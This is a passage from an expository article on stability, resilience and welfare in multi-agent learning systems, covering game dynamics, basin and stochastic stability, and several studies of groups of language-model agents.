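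The forecast can be coarse. In Shapley's game, agents using fictitious play cycle through only six of the nine combinations, but the sink contains all nine because arrows also connect combinations that give the switching agent equal payoffs. Finding the sinks takes little more time than reading the full table of payoffs, but with 20 agents and two options each, that table has more than a million combinations. Hakim and colleagues note that the problem becomes extremely hard when a game is described compactly instead of by a table, for instance as a network in which each agent's payoff depends only on its neighbours.

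### Publishers competing to be quoted

Dekel and colleagues studied a case where a company can choose the game. Publishers want an AI search system to cite them, so they edit their documents to resemble the answers it gives. But the system writes its answers from their documents, so every edit also changes the answers they are trying to match.

The rule for sharing out credit determines whether this process ends. Suppose that three publishers' documents are at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 on a line, that the answer is their average, and that the closest document gets all the credit. The first publisher can move to 0.65, halfway between the other two. The average is then also 0.65, so the first publisher gets all the credit. The second publisher responds by moving to 0.675, halfway between its rivals, and takes all the credit. The third then moves to 0.6625, and so on. The credit keeps moving from one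 publisher to another, even though the documents get closer together and would seem to be settling down to someone who measured only their positions.

In their main simulations, five publishers placed documents on a square and paid a penalty for straying from their original text. In each round, one publisher that could gain from an edit made the best edit available. Dekel and colleagues ran each setting 500 times and counted a run as converging if, within 1,000 rounds, no publisher could gain more than a millionth from another edit. They compared three rules:

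| Rule for sharing credit | Answer uses all five documents | Answer uses only the closest few |
|---|---|---|
| All to the closest document | Almost never converges | Almost never converges |
| Smoothly more to closer documents (softmax) | Always converged | Converged less often |
| In a straight line with relative closeness | Always converged | Converged less often |

Publishers are proven to settle down only under the straight-line rule, and only when the answer uses every document, because their contest is then a potential game. The softmax rule can produce endless cycles if it favours the closest document strongly enough, though it never did in these simulations when the answer used every document. Real search systems usually select a few documents from a very large number, which is the less stable case.

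This study models publishers as points on a square, and no language model writes or reads any text, so the convergence rates aren't forecasts for real websites. More generally, a platform can change whether the agents around it settle down without changing the agents themselves. But the platform's operator may not want them to settle. When answers also drew on the platform's own knowledge, giving all the credit to the closest document produced more relevant answers and citations than the other two rules.

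### Measuring agents while they learn

Rudd-Jones and colleagues studied learning agents without first averaging away their randomness. They trained agents that use neural networks to estimate the value of each action, and estimated two quantities from each run. The first is the Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which nearby paths separate. It is negative if the paths converge, about zero if they cycle, and positive if they are chaotic. The second is the dimension of the region where the agents end up, which is about 0 for a fixed point, about 1 for a simple cycle, and a non-integer above 1 for chaos. The table gives averages over eight runs.

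| Game | Lyapunov exponent | Dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | about 0 | 0.44 |
| Shared payoff of 4, 3 or 0 | about 0 | 0.63 |
| Chicken (both lose if neither gives way) | about 0 | 0.76 |
| Matching pennies | 0.039 | 1.15 |
| Three agents spreading out over landmarks | about 0 | 0.44 |

Matching pennies stands out, as the theory predicts for a game without a strict equilibrium. Its exponent of 0.039 means that a small gap between two paths doubles about every 18 steps. A positive exponent normally indicates chaos, but Rudd-Jones and colleagues describe the behaviour as cycling, which fits a dimension close to 1. Randomness in the training can also drive nearby paths apart, and they acknowledge that estimates from a limited number of steps may be unreliable.

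Training settings mattered as well as the game. In matching pennies, the agents cycled less when they gave future payoffs nearly as much weight as present ones. Learning converged to a fixed point when random exploration eventually stopped, but a little continuing exploration kept the agents cycling. This fixed point may not be an equilibrium, because an agent that has stopped exploring may never discover that another option has become better.

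### Do these results apply to language models?

Language-model agents seldom follow any of these learning rules. A deployed model usually keeps the same weights from one conversation to the next and adapts by reading a record of what has happened so far. Its output is also partly random. The impossibility theorem covers only rules without memory or randomness, so it doesn't directly apply. The strict-equilibrium theorem covers a family of algorithms, and there is no particular reason to expect a language model to behave like one of them.

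The people who run the agents may come closer to following these rules. An operator might track how well several models or prompts have done and gradually shift work to the better ones. This is roughly "follow the regularized leader", with the models or prompts as the options. If many operators do this while their agents deal with each other, the theorem suggests that each operator can settle on a single model or prompt, but not on a lasting mixture.

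Simultaneous moves can cause trouble however agents learn. Copies of one model that receive the same news at the same moment may switch together and overshoot, even when they share a goal. Computers on a shared network have a similar problem when their messages collide, and they solve it by each waiting a random time before resending. Agents could do the same, as long as each copy picks its own random delay.

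Researchers can also test groups of language models for chaos, because the test needs only a record of behaviour. They could start the same group several times with slightly different histories and measure how quickly the runs diverge. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so researchers would also need runs with identical histories as a baseline. Only divergence beyond that baseline would show that the small differences in history mattered.

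## How large a shock, or how many small ones, can the system take?

If a state is asymptotically stable, the system is guaranteed to return to it after any small enough push, but "small enough" may mean tiny. People who depend on a group of agents also need to know how large a push the group can recover from and what happens if the pushes keep coming.

The usual word for this is "resilience", which has at least three meanings.

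### Three meanings of resilience

Engineering resilience is the speed at which a system returns to its earlier state after a disturbance. Ecological resilience is the size of the largest disturbance from which it can still return. Krakovská and colleagues trace the second idea to a 1973 paper by the ecologist C. S. Holling, who wanted a measure of whether a system would persist through large changes. In a third sense, a system is resilient if it keeps functioning, even in a changed form. Meyer notes in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Resilience in Ecology* (2015) that Holling's examples of resilient systems included forests that pass through different basins of attraction over several decades.

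Suppose a disturbance leaves 90% of a population hunting the stag. Replicator dynamics brings the share back to 99% after about 2.9 units of time. From 76%, recovery takes about 7.3 units. From 74%, the population never recovers, and everyone ends up hunting hares. In the ecological sense, the drop to 74% was too large. But each hunter still gets a payoff of 3 instead of 4, so in the third sense the population still performs three-quarters of its function.

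The answer also depends on how long people can wait for the system to recover. Someone who needs the stag hunters back within 5 units of time can rely on recovery from 90% but not from 76%. Meyer cites engineers who make the same point about a system that is resilient over 50 years but not over 20.

Ecologists use another word, resistance, for how little an outside event moves the system. If one developer supplies 40% of the agents, one bad update moves the population past the boundary. If four developers supply 10% each, one bad update leaves 90% hunting the stag. The second population is more resistant, although the basin is the same size in both cases.

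### Basin stability

When everyone hunts the stag, the population can recover if just under a quarter of its agents switch to catching hares, because the boundary between the basins is at 3/4 stag hunters. When everyone catches hares, it can recover even if just under three-quarters switch to hunting the stag, so the worse outcome can absorb a shock three times as large.

Basin stability, which Peter Menck and colleagues introduced in 2013, turns this into a probability. If ρ(x) is the probability density of the states in which a shock might leave the system, the basin stability of a state with basin B is

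S = ∫ ρ(x) dx, taken over all x in B.

The basin stability of an equilibrium is the chance that the system will return to it after a random shock. If a shock is equally likely to leave any share of the population hunting the stag, the basin stability of stag hunting is 25% and that of hare catching is 75%.

Basin stability depends heavily on which shocks one expects, so a figure for it means little without the distribution of shocks used to calculate it. If shocks convert a random share of the stag hunters between 0 and 30%, the basin stability of stag hunting is 25/30, or about 83%. If they never convert more than 20%, it is 100%.

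An average over random shocks can also hide a weak spot. Krakovská and colleagues give a two-variable example whose basin is shaped like a flower with seven petals. In one version, the basin extends 2.01 from the rest point along each petal but only 0.01 in the gaps between them. A shock that moves the system to a random point within a distance of 1 leaves it in the basin about 62% of the time. But someone who wanted to dislodge the system would need to push it only slightly more than 0.01 in the right direction. Basin stability is therefore a reasonable measure when shocks are accidental, but the distance to the nearest edge is a safer one when someone may be choosing the shock to do damage.

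A large basin does not make a state desirable either. In *Basin stability and limit cycles in a conceptual model for climate tipping*, Wunderling, Gelbrecht and colleagues (2020) modelled five parts of the climate system that can tip, or shift abruptly, including the Greenland ice sheet and the Amazon rainforest. They ran more than 3.5 billion simulations to cover the uncertainty about temperature thresholds and interactions. At more than 4°C of warming, states in which four or all five parts had tipped had the largest basin. A regulator who tried only to maximise basin stability would favour such a state, just as they would favour hare catching.

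### Shocks that arrive before the last one has worn off

Basin stability assumes that the system has nearly returned to its rest point before the next shock arrives. Suppose an update switches 15% of all agents from hunting stag to hunting hares, and later a second update does the same. After the first, 85% still hunt stag. That share must climb above 90% before the second update, which takes about 0.93 units of time. If the second update comes sooner, stag hunting dies out, although the population would have recovered from either update alone.

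Meyer points out that engineering resilience therefore affects ecological resilience when shocks repeat. If every payoff were ten times as large, the population would need 0.093 units of time before the second update.

If agents switch from stag to hare steadily instead of in batches, whether the population stays above the boundary depends on its maximum speed of recovery, not its speed near the rest point. Above the boundary, replicator dynamics pulls the population back fastest when about 88% hunt the stag, at a rate of 5.5% of the population per unit of time. If agents switch more slowly than that, the share of stag hunters falls somewhat until the pull balances the switching. If they switch faster, the population eventually crosses the boundary, however few agents switch at any one moment. To dislodge a population of hare catchers, agents would have to switch in the other direction at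 more than about 38% per unit of time, nearly seven times as fast.

### When the payoffs change

The shocks so far change what agents do, but others change the payoffs of strategies. Cabrales (2000) distinguishes individual changes of strategy, which are unrelated to each other, from shocks that affect everyone who uses a strategy, such as a change in demand for what they sell. In a very large population, the individual changes average out to a low, steady rate, but shocks to payoffs do not average out because they affect everyone using the strategy at once.

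The boundary between the basins is at h/4, where h is the payoff from catching hares, which has been 3 until now. If the price of hares rises enough to make h 3.6, the boundary moves to 90%, and a population of stag hunters can absorb the loss of just under 10% of its members instead of just under 25%. It also recovers more slowly, with small deviations halving every 1.7 units of time instead of 0.69. Researchers call this critical slowing down and have proposed using it as a warning that a system is close to losing a stable state.

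Once h is above 4, hares are better whatever the partner does, so stag hunting is no longer an equilibrium and the population switches to hares. If h then returns to 3, everyone hunting the stag is asymptotically stable again, but so is everyone catching hares, and the population stays there. Changing this payoff alone would bring the stag hunters back only if h fell to 0, so that the few who still tried the stag did better than everyone else. This dependence on history is called hysteresis.

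Some changes are even harder to reverse. If hunting the stag alone used up equipment worth 1, h would have to fall to −1, which is impossible if the worst a hare catcher can do is come home with nothing. Meyer describes the same problem in lakes. Phosphorus from farms turns a clear lake murky, and in some lakes even cutting the inflow to zero wouldn't make the water clear again, because the inflow would have to be negative.

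But whether a change is irreversible depends on what people can alter. Dredging the phosphorus from the bottom can restore some of these lakes. In the stag hunt, an insurer could guarantee a payoff of 3.5 to anyone who hunts the stag alone. The first few stag hunters would then do better than the hare catchers around them, and others would copy them. Once everyone hunted the stag, the insurer would have no claims to pay.

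### Errors that never stop

Even a population that recovers from every likely shock may not stay where it is forever. If agents keep making occasional mistakes, eventually enough of them will err at the same time to push the population over the boundary.

*Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Foster and Young, 1990) introduced a definition of stability for systems that are repeatedly disturbed. A state is stochastically stable if the share of time the system spends there in the long run does not shrink to zero as disturbances become ever rarer. The paper showed that this definition differs from both the ESS and the attractor (a state or set of states that draws in everything nearby).

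Finding the stochastically stable state in the stag hunt mostly means counting errors. Suppose there are 20 agents, each making the best reply to what the other 19 did last. If everyone hunts the stag and four agents switch by mistake, each remaining stag hunter still sees 15 of the 19 others hunting the stag. That is 79%, above the 75% needed to make the stag worthwhile, so the population recovers. With five mistakes, a stag hunter sees only 14 of 19, or 74%, and switches to hares. Five errors can therefore be enough to end stag hunting. By the same reasoning, it takes about 15 errors to get a population of hare catchers to hunt the stag again.

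If each agent errs independently on 1% of days, five or more of the 20 will err on the same day about once in 2,000 years, and fifteen or more about once in 2 × 10²³ years. Over a long enough period, the population therefore spends almost all its time catching hares, and that share grows as errors become rarer, so only hare catching is stochastically stable.

In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) studied symmetric games with two options, in which both agents choosing the same option is a strict equilibrium. They found that the long run favours the risk-dominant equilibrium, the one whose option is the better reply to a partner who is equally likely to choose either. In the stag hunt, that option is catching hares, which yields 3 against such a partner, while hunting the stag yields 2 on average. Peyton Young published a related analysis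 of how conventions evolve in the same year.

This result favours agents aligned with human welfare. When 20 hunters count both households' food, their threshold falls from 3/4 to 3/8. It then takes about 12 errors to end stag hunting but only 8 to restore it, so stag hunting is the stochastically stable outcome. Standard A, the better of the two standards, is also stochastically stable. In any symmetric game with two agents, two options and one shared payoff, a mismatch gives an agent the same payoff whichever option it chose, so the better of the two equilibria is always risk-dominant. This isn't guaranteed for faithful agents. The argument also doesn't automatically extend to games with more agents or more options.

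It also assumes that errors are equally likely in every state. Suppose agents err 10% of the time while everyone catches hares, perhaps because hungry hunters experiment more, but only 0.01% of the time while everyone hunts the stag. Then 15 simultaneous errors among hare catchers are about 60,000 times as likely as five among stag hunters, so in the long run the group mostly hunts the stag. The update rule matters too. Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo showed in 1996 that agents who imitate successful others, instead of working out a best reply, can end up at the equilibrium with the higher payoff.

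### How long is the long run?

Stochastic stability describes where a system spends its time in the long run, which can be longer than any period anyone cares about. For example, a company that plans to replace its agents next spring has little interest in an event that happens once in 2,000 years.

How long stag hunting lasts depends on the error rate and the number of agents. If each of the 20 agents errs 10% of the time instead of 1%, five or more err together about every 23 days. With 200 agents and the same error rate, ending stag hunting takes 50 simultaneous errors, which happen about once in 3 million years.

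This is why two correct analyses of the same population can reach opposite conclusions. If errors are rare and independent, then for any fixed period, such as a century, a large enough population of stag hunters will almost certainly still be hunting stag at the end. But for any fixed population size, if the period is long enough, the population will almost certainly have switched to hares, and it will hunt them for nearly all the remaining time. The result depends on whether the population or the time span goes to infinity first, which mathematicians call the order of limits. Replicator dynamics is the first kind of analysis, since it treats the population as so large that chance cancels out. Benaïm and Weibull (2003) study when equations of this sort are good approximations to populations whose members change strategy at random.

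Who deals with whom can matter as much as how many agents there are. Glenn Ellison showed in 1993 that a large population in which anyone may meet anyone can stay in the equilibrium it started in for a very long time, while one in which agents meet only their neighbours can reach the risk-dominant equilibrium quickly. Suppose the hunters stand in a ring and each hunts half the time with one neighbour and half with the other. A stag hunter with one hare-hunting neighbour averages 2, less than it would get from hares, so it switches. If two neighbours hunt hares by mistake on the same day, each now has a hare-hunting neighbour and so continues to hunt hares, and the switch spreads around the ring. At an error rate of 1%, this happens about every 500 days in a ring of 20 and about every 50 days in a ring of 200. The larger group is more fragile here because it has more pairs of neighbours who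 could make the mistake together.

All these waiting times assume that agents err independently. But twenty agents that run on the same model might all misread the same unusual message, so a single event could cause many errors that would rarely coincide if they were independent. For AI agents, I expect such shared errors to matter far more than the slow accumulation of independent ones.

### Conventions overturned by a committed minority

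Deliberate pressure doesn't depend on coincidence. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) tested how much of this pressure a group of language models could absorb. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of two letters. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw a record of its last few rounds (five in most tests) but wasn't told that it belonged to a larger group.

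On their own, the groups settled on a shared letter. To test how stable this agreement was, Ashery and colleagues started each group in full agreement on one letter and then added agents that always chose the other. The table shows how many of these committed agents it took to convert the rest. The "stronger" letter is the one that groups of that model settled on more often.

| Model | To overturn the stronger letter | To overturn the weaker letter |
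|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10 of 24 (42%) | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. For comparison, a similar experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%.

These figures measure ecological resilience, the size of the shock that a convention can absorb. The groups did well in the third sense of resilience even when they lost their convention, because they then matched just as successfully on the other letter. The change would matter only if someone outside the group cared which letter it used.

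Both letters had the same payoff, so payoffs can't explain why one was harder to dislodge. Testing agents individually could not have revealed the difference either, because agents with no history chose the two letters about equally often, and a preference appeared only after a few rounds with others. Ashery and colleagues also found that agents strayed more often from the weaker conventions, so the assumption that error rates are equal in every state may well be false for language models.

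The exact percentages are less certain because they come from three runs per test for Llama 3 and ten for the other models. In the tests on those other models, the committed agents had to succeed within 30 rounds per agent, so a smaller group might have succeeded with more time.

*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to larger sets of conventions and to four other open-weight models. The threshold could vary a lot from run to run in small groups, but it settled at a stable value as groups grew. This is a reason for caution about figures from 24 agents. Because the share of committed agents needed to tip a group stops changing, size doesn't protect a group against them as it does against independent errors.

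They found that the share of committed agents needed to change a group's convention depends on both the existing convention and the one replacing it. In groups of one DeepSeek model, committed agents making up 3% of the group could switch it from one convention to another, but switching it back took more than 63%. Between one of these two conventions and a third, the thresholds were much closer, at 21% and 29%. For some pairs in Llama groups, even the smallest committed minority broke up the existing convention, but no minority could establish the other one, so the group never settled. A convention that withstands one rival may therefore be weak against another, so testing it against a single rival can make it look safer than it is.

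### Groups with failing members

Agents can also break down. *ResMAS* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of 10 to 20 language-model agents that answered questions together. Each agent gave its own answer, revised it twice after seeing the answers of the agents linked to it, and then voted. In every round, each agent had a probability p of giving a random answer instead.

Their measure of resilience is the group's average accuracy as p goes from 0 to 1, divided by its accuracy when nothing fails. Suppose a group's accuracy is 80% when p is 0, then 80%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% as p rises to 1 in steps of 0.2. Its average accuracy, estimated from those points, is 55%, so its resilience is 55/80, or about 0.69. Because the failures go on throughout, this measures how well the group keeps working, not whether it recovers.

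Groups kept more of their accuracy than single agents did, and more agents and more links generally helped. Zhou and colleagues then trained a language model to design the links and used another to rewrite each agent's instructions, for example to warn the agent about misleading answers from others. With 10 agents and 10 links, this raised resilience on difficult mathematics problems to 0.81, compared with 0.49 to 0.79 for four existing design methods. Across all three question sets and every group size, their designs scored between 0.77 and 0.86. In one example, their method gave every agent the same number of links, while the weakest of the other methods connected many agents to a single hub.

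A group can score high on resilience and still be inaccurate. A group that was right 30% of the time, with or without failures, would score a perfect 1. When Zhou and colleagues optimised for accuracy instead, accuracy rose and resilience fell slightly, so designers may have to choose between them.

The benefit of having more agents also depends on their failures being independent. If 11 agents each fail independently 20% of the time, a majority fails only about 1.2% of the time. If they are copies that all fail on the same questions, a majority fails 20% of the time, and the other ten add nothing.

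### People and language models in the same orchard

*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents in a game about a shared resource. Players collect apples from six trees. Apples grow back faster when more remain on the tree, but a tree that loses its last apple disappears for good. One extra player, a simple program, harvested greedily throughout. Between one and three shocks also removed each apple with a probability of 30%, 50% or 70%, but spared trees that were down to one apple.

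The score compares four things with a baseline without disruption: the number of apples, the number of trees, how equally players shared the harvest, and how long they waited between apples. It covers both the decline after a shock and the recovery, so it mixes the size of the loss with the speed of return. The group's welfare has to persist, but its particular behaviours can change. A score of 1 means the group did as well as the baseline. The score is the harmonic mean of the four parts, so a single bad result lowers it sharply. Scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0.25 give about 0.57, whereas their ordinary average is about 0.81.

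People scored higher than the GPT-4 agents, and their scores held up as the shocks became more severe. Being able to talk helped people only a little. When the GPT-4 agents couldn't communicate, their scores fell sharply under more severe shocks. Exchanging messages raised the agents' scores at every level of disruption, but the scores still dropped sharply when shocks were both frequent and severe.

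The difference seems to arise mainly because people tended to leave the last apple on the tree, while the GPT-4 agents tended to take it. The agents usually exhausted the orchard within 250 steps, so Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues ran a longer version, with 1,000 steps and slower regrowth, only with people. About 60% of the trees survived, and groups that could talk scored above 0.79 in all nine combinations of shocks.

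These results may not hold for newer models, since GPT-4 is several generations old and had to play from written descriptions of the map. The scoring also makes it hard to tell fragility from poor harvesting. All the groups were compared with the same baseline, so a group that would have stripped the trees even without shocks also gets a low score.

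## Does what people value last, whatever the agents do?

The orchard experiment scored groups on how many apples and trees were left, not on whether the players kept the same habits. People who depend on a group of agents usually care about results like these, such as enough food or fair prices. The agents' behaviour matters to them only insofar as it affects those results.

A safe set is the set of states in which a stated requirement holds. Suppose the requirement in the stag hunt is that hunters get at least 2.5 on average. As before, the average payoff is 4x² + 3(1 − x) when a share x of them hunts the stag. The average is 4 at the stable state x = 1 and 3 at the stable state x = 0, so both are in the safe set. But it is below 2.5 whenever x is between 1/4 and 1/2, because so many stag hunters catch nothing. Its minimum is about 2.44, at x = 3/8.

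| Share hunting the stag | Average payoff | What replicator dynamics does next |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | Nothing changes |
| 70% | 2.86 | The average falls below 2.5, then recovers to 3 |
| 37.5% | 2.44 | The average recovers to 3 |
| 20% | 2.56 | The average rises to 3 |
| 0% | 3 | Nothing changes |

A population that moves gradually from one stable state to the other therefore falls below the floor on the way, although both states meet it. If 70% hunt the stag at first, the average drops below 2.5 after about 1.7 units of time and stays there for another 0.75. Checking only the two stable states would miss this drop.

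### Staying in the safe set

A set is forward invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves. In 1942 the mathematician Mitio Nagumo showed that, for smooth update rules, a set is forward invariant if and only if the rule never points outwards at the set's edge, so it is enough to check the edge.

The safe set in the stag hunt fails this test. When half the population hunts the stag, the average is exactly 2.5 and the share of stag hunters is falling, so the population is about to leave the set. Two parts of the set pass, because the average never falls below the floor if at least 75% of the population hunts the stag, or if no more than 25% does. At 60%, the average is 2.64, but it will fall below the floor unless something changes.

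A stricter version of invariance requires the system to stay in the set under every disturbance up to a stated size. Franco Blanchini's 1999 survey *Set Invariance in Control* covers how to design systems that meet this requirement. Suppose updates can switch agents from hunting stag to hunting hares at a rate of up to 5% of the population per unit of time. The population is then sure to stay above the floor only if at least about 85% of it starts out hunting stag, compared with 75% without the switching.

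Viability, a concept developed by the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin, is weaker. A state is viable if at least one available course of action keeps the system safe from then on. Suppose a village council can add up to 0.5 to the payoff of everyone who hunts the stag. Stag hunting then spreads whenever more than 62.5% do it, so the council can rescue a population at 70%. It can't rescue one at 60%, although that population is still above the floor. (The floor counts only the food that hunters bring home, not the council's payments.)

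The council therefore has to act before any failure is visible. A population that starts at 70% passes 62.5% after about one unit of time, when hunters still average 2.69. The average doesn't reach the floor of 2.5 until 0.7 units later, when it is too late for the council to act.

### "Never" and "eventually"

In computer science, a safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. "Hunters never average less than 2.5" is a safety property, and a single morning with a lower average would refute it. "Hunters eventually average 4" is a liveness property, which no finite record can refute because the hunters might still reach that average later.

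A group can meet one requirement without the other. If everyone catches hares forever, the average never falls below 3, but it never reaches 4. The two requirements can also conflict. A population of hare catchers that gradually switches to hunting stags has to pass through the range between 25% and 50%, where the average is too low. It can avoid this only if at least a quarter of the population switches at once. Otherwise, people must either accept a temporary loss or give up the better outcome.

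Ecologists use a related concept called permanence. A system is permanent if every type present at the start eventually stays above some minimum share, which must be the same for all starting points. The population doesn't have to settle down. Rock-paper-scissors is permanent if a win gains more than a defeat loses, because the population then spirals in to the even mix. If wins and losses cancel exactly, it isn't permanent, because a population that starts close to losing a type keeps coming close to losing it.

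For example, if 98% of agents start out playing rock and 1% play each of paper and scissors, each type's share will at some point fall to about 0.04%. In a group of 1,000, that is less than one agent, so the type would probably disappear. Permanence allows such a dip before shares recover to safer levels, so a small group may need a minimum share for each type that holds at all times.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that AI systems help form what their users want, so satisfying a user's present preferences isn't enough. They propose that, throughout any change, the user's values should remain coherent, grounded in good information and protected from manipulation, and that the user should endorse them on reflection.

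### Stable systems with bad results

Computer scientists use the price of anarchy to measure how bad an equilibrium can be. It is the best possible total payoff divided by the total at the worst Nash equilibrium. Two stag hunters can get 8 together but only 6 if both catch hares, so the price of anarchy is 8/6, or about 1.33. This ratio covers only equilibria. In a large population moving from stag to hares, the average payoff falls as low as 2.44, and the best possible average is about 1.64 times that.

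The measure also depends on payoffs that stay the same while agents adapt. In a model by three researchers at Google DeepMind, what people value changes too. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, suppose that everyone has a personal AI assistant, which keeps a record of its user's values and influences them in turn. On a single scale, let V be the user's values, M the assistant's record of them, and E the values that would serve the user best in current conditions. In the simplest version:

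- V changes at rate α(M − V) + w(E − V).
- M changes at rate λ(V − M).

Here α is the strength of the assistant's influence, w is how fast the user learns from experience, and λ is how fast the assistant updates its record. The simulations use default values of α = 0.1, w = 0.05 and λ = 0.1.

If conditions change at a steady pace, a user without an assistant trails them by 20 steps. With an assistant of default strength, the user trails by 40 steps, and if α is 0.5, by 120. The assistant's record is always 10 steps behind the user's values, however strong its influence, so it matches them as well as ever and the user has no sign that anything is wrong. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. It arises because the assistant is faithful to the user's past values.

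In this version, the assistants slow change but don't make people more alike. Once conditions stop changing, the record catches up with the user and the assistant no longer pulls in any direction. Values narrow for other reasons, including that people move towards the average values of those around them and that developers build a single set of values into every assistant.

Suppose values of +1 suit one group best, values of −1 suit another, and the developer's values are at 0. The table gives the first group's final position with w at its default value. The second group ends up equally far on the other side of 0.

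| Pull towards the middle | First group ends at |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Other people (strength 0.05) | 0.33 |
| Developer's values (strength 0.05) | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.25 |

Tomašev and colleagues prove that the version with social influence is asymptotically stable for any positive settings. Because its equations are linear, the basin of attraction includes every starting point. The two groups return to the same narrowed positions however far a shock pushes them apart. The same is true with the developer's pull added. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that stability isn't always desirable in such a system.

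This partly supports Zuckerberg's objection to systems built around a single set of values. But in the same model, the assistants that hold their users back are the kind he prefers, which serve one person's goals.

The model uses no data from real users, and its assumptions produce much of the narrowing, since people who keep averaging their values with others' are bound to become more alike. Tomašev and colleagues describe a variant in which people ignore anyone whose values differ too much from their own, and several distinct groups can last. The model also treats adapting to current conditions as good. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that if the change in conditions were a loss of human rights protections, people might be better off with assistants that slowed their adaptation.

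### Unsettled systems with better results

Agents that never settle can also do much better than they would at equilibrium. In *Beyond the Nash Equilibrium Barrier* (2011), Kleinberg, Ligett and colleagues studied three agents in a ring, each choosing heads or tails. An agent gets nothing if its choice matches that of the agent before it, 1 if it chooses heads and the agent before it chooses tails, and M if it chooses tails and the agent before it chooses heads.

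Suppose M is 10. Whenever the three agents' choices are not all the same, one agent gets 10, another gets 1, and the third gets 0, for a total of 11. In the only Nash equilibrium, each agent chooses tails with probability 10/11, so all three choose tails about 75% of the time and get nothing. Their combined payoff averages 2.73. If they tossed fair coins instead, each agent would earn 2.75 on average.

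Under replicator dynamics, the agents almost never settle at the equilibrium. Whichever agent has nothing gains by switching, but that leaves another agent with nothing, so the choices keep cycling through six combinations, all with a total of 11.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that the total rises whenever it is at or below its equilibrium level, except at the equilibrium itself. The states with a higher total therefore pass Nagumo's test, and if M is above 5, the agents eventually enter this region and never leave, unless all three start with exactly the same mix of heads and tails. In that case, they stay identical and settle at the poor equilibrium. Copies of a single model might start this way, though any small difference between them would grow.

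Whether this system counts as stable depends on what should persist. No combination of choices lasts, but *Beating the Best Nash without Regret* (Ligett and Piliouras, 2011) describes the cycle itself as a "globally stable cyclic attractor". The total payoff is secure, but each agent's own payoff isn't, because the agents take turns getting nothing. With M = 10, each of the long turns eventually lasts about 11 times as long as the one before, so a floor on the total does little for an agent that can't wait.

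The result also holds for larger rings with an odd number of agents, which *Poincaré-Bendixson Limit Sets in Multi-Agent Learning* (2021) covers. With five agents and M = 3, the total is 3.75 at the equilibrium and 8 on the cycle. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) reports that payoffs can also be much better on a cycle than at the equilibrium in a different three-player game, devised by James Jordan. But cycling doesn't guarantee good payoffs, since the two agents that swap standards every day also never settle, and they earn nothing.

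*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives a more practical example. It simulates AI developers that choose whether to make safe or unsafe products. Users either always adopt a product, never adopt one, or follow a news outlet's recommendation. A good outlet judges developers correctly 90% of the time, but following it lowers a user's payoff by 0.05. A bad outlet recommends products at random, and following it carries no such penalty. The table shows users' average payoff.

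| User's strategy | Safe developer | Unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|
| Always adopt | 0.40 | −0.80 |
| Follow the good outlet | 0.31 | −0.13 |
| Follow the bad outlet | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 |

Developers get 0.4 when a user adopts their product, and making it safe costs them 0.2. If all users follow the good outlet, a safe developer earns 0.16 on average and an unsafe one earns 0.04, so safe products spread. Once more than about 88% of developers are safe, users do better by adopting everything and not paying for the news. Unsafe developers then earn 0.4 and safe ones only 0.2, so unsafe products spread again. This makes the good outlet worth following again, and the cycle repeats.

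In the stable state, every developer is unsafe and no user adopts anything. Following the good outlet can't undermine this state, because the outlet's occasional mistakes and its cost give a follower a payoff of −0.13, compared with 0 for not adopting. In two simulations that started with the four user strategies equally common, the cycle continued when half the developers were safe at first, but the system collapsed into the stable state when only 45% were.

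Correia da Fonseca and colleagues then tried more than a million starting points with somewhat different costs, and 38.6% of them led to collapse. If every starting point is equally likely, this percentage is the basin stability of collapse. It might differ under standard replicator dynamics, because the growth rates in their equations include an extra factor. In simulations of 100 users and 50 developers who occasionally tried strategies at random, populations that began in the collapsed state consistently escaped it.

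Which outcome is safer depends on the type of requirement. In the collapsed state, nobody uses AI products, so no user is harmed by one. In the cycle, people get useful products, but some users are harmed each time unsafe developers spread. A regulator who cared only about preventing harm to users would prefer the collapse.

### When stability does imply something about welfare

Stability and good results are linked for one kind of equilibrium. An outcome is weakly Pareto optimal if no other outcome makes every agent better off. When both booking agents hoard tables, the outcome is not weakly Pareto optimal, because both would do better if neither hoarded.

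So and Ma (2025), in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, consider equilibria in which agents randomise over their options. They suppose that each agent keeps adjusting its mix in a direction that raises its own payoff, without knowing what the others want or how they learn. An equilibrium is uniformly stable if every eigenvalue of the linear approximation to these dynamics is purely imaginary, whichever rules of this sort the agents use. Small deviations then circle the equilibrium, at least in that approximation. They can't all shrink, which is also true at the stag hunt's mixed equilibrium.

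Their theorem applies if this condition holds throughout a region around the equilibrium. Then no small joint change can make every agent better off, "up to strategic equivalence". The stag hunt helps show why joint gains and instability go together. At the mixed equilibrium, both hunters would gain if both became slightly more likely to hunt the stag. That shift also makes the stag more attractive to each of them, so they move further from the equilibrium. In matching pennies, one agent's gain is the other's loss, so no joint change helps both, and deviations circle the equilibrium.

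The converse of the theorem is false, because some unstable equilibria, including the one in Kleinberg and colleagues' game, also leave no joint gains of this kind.

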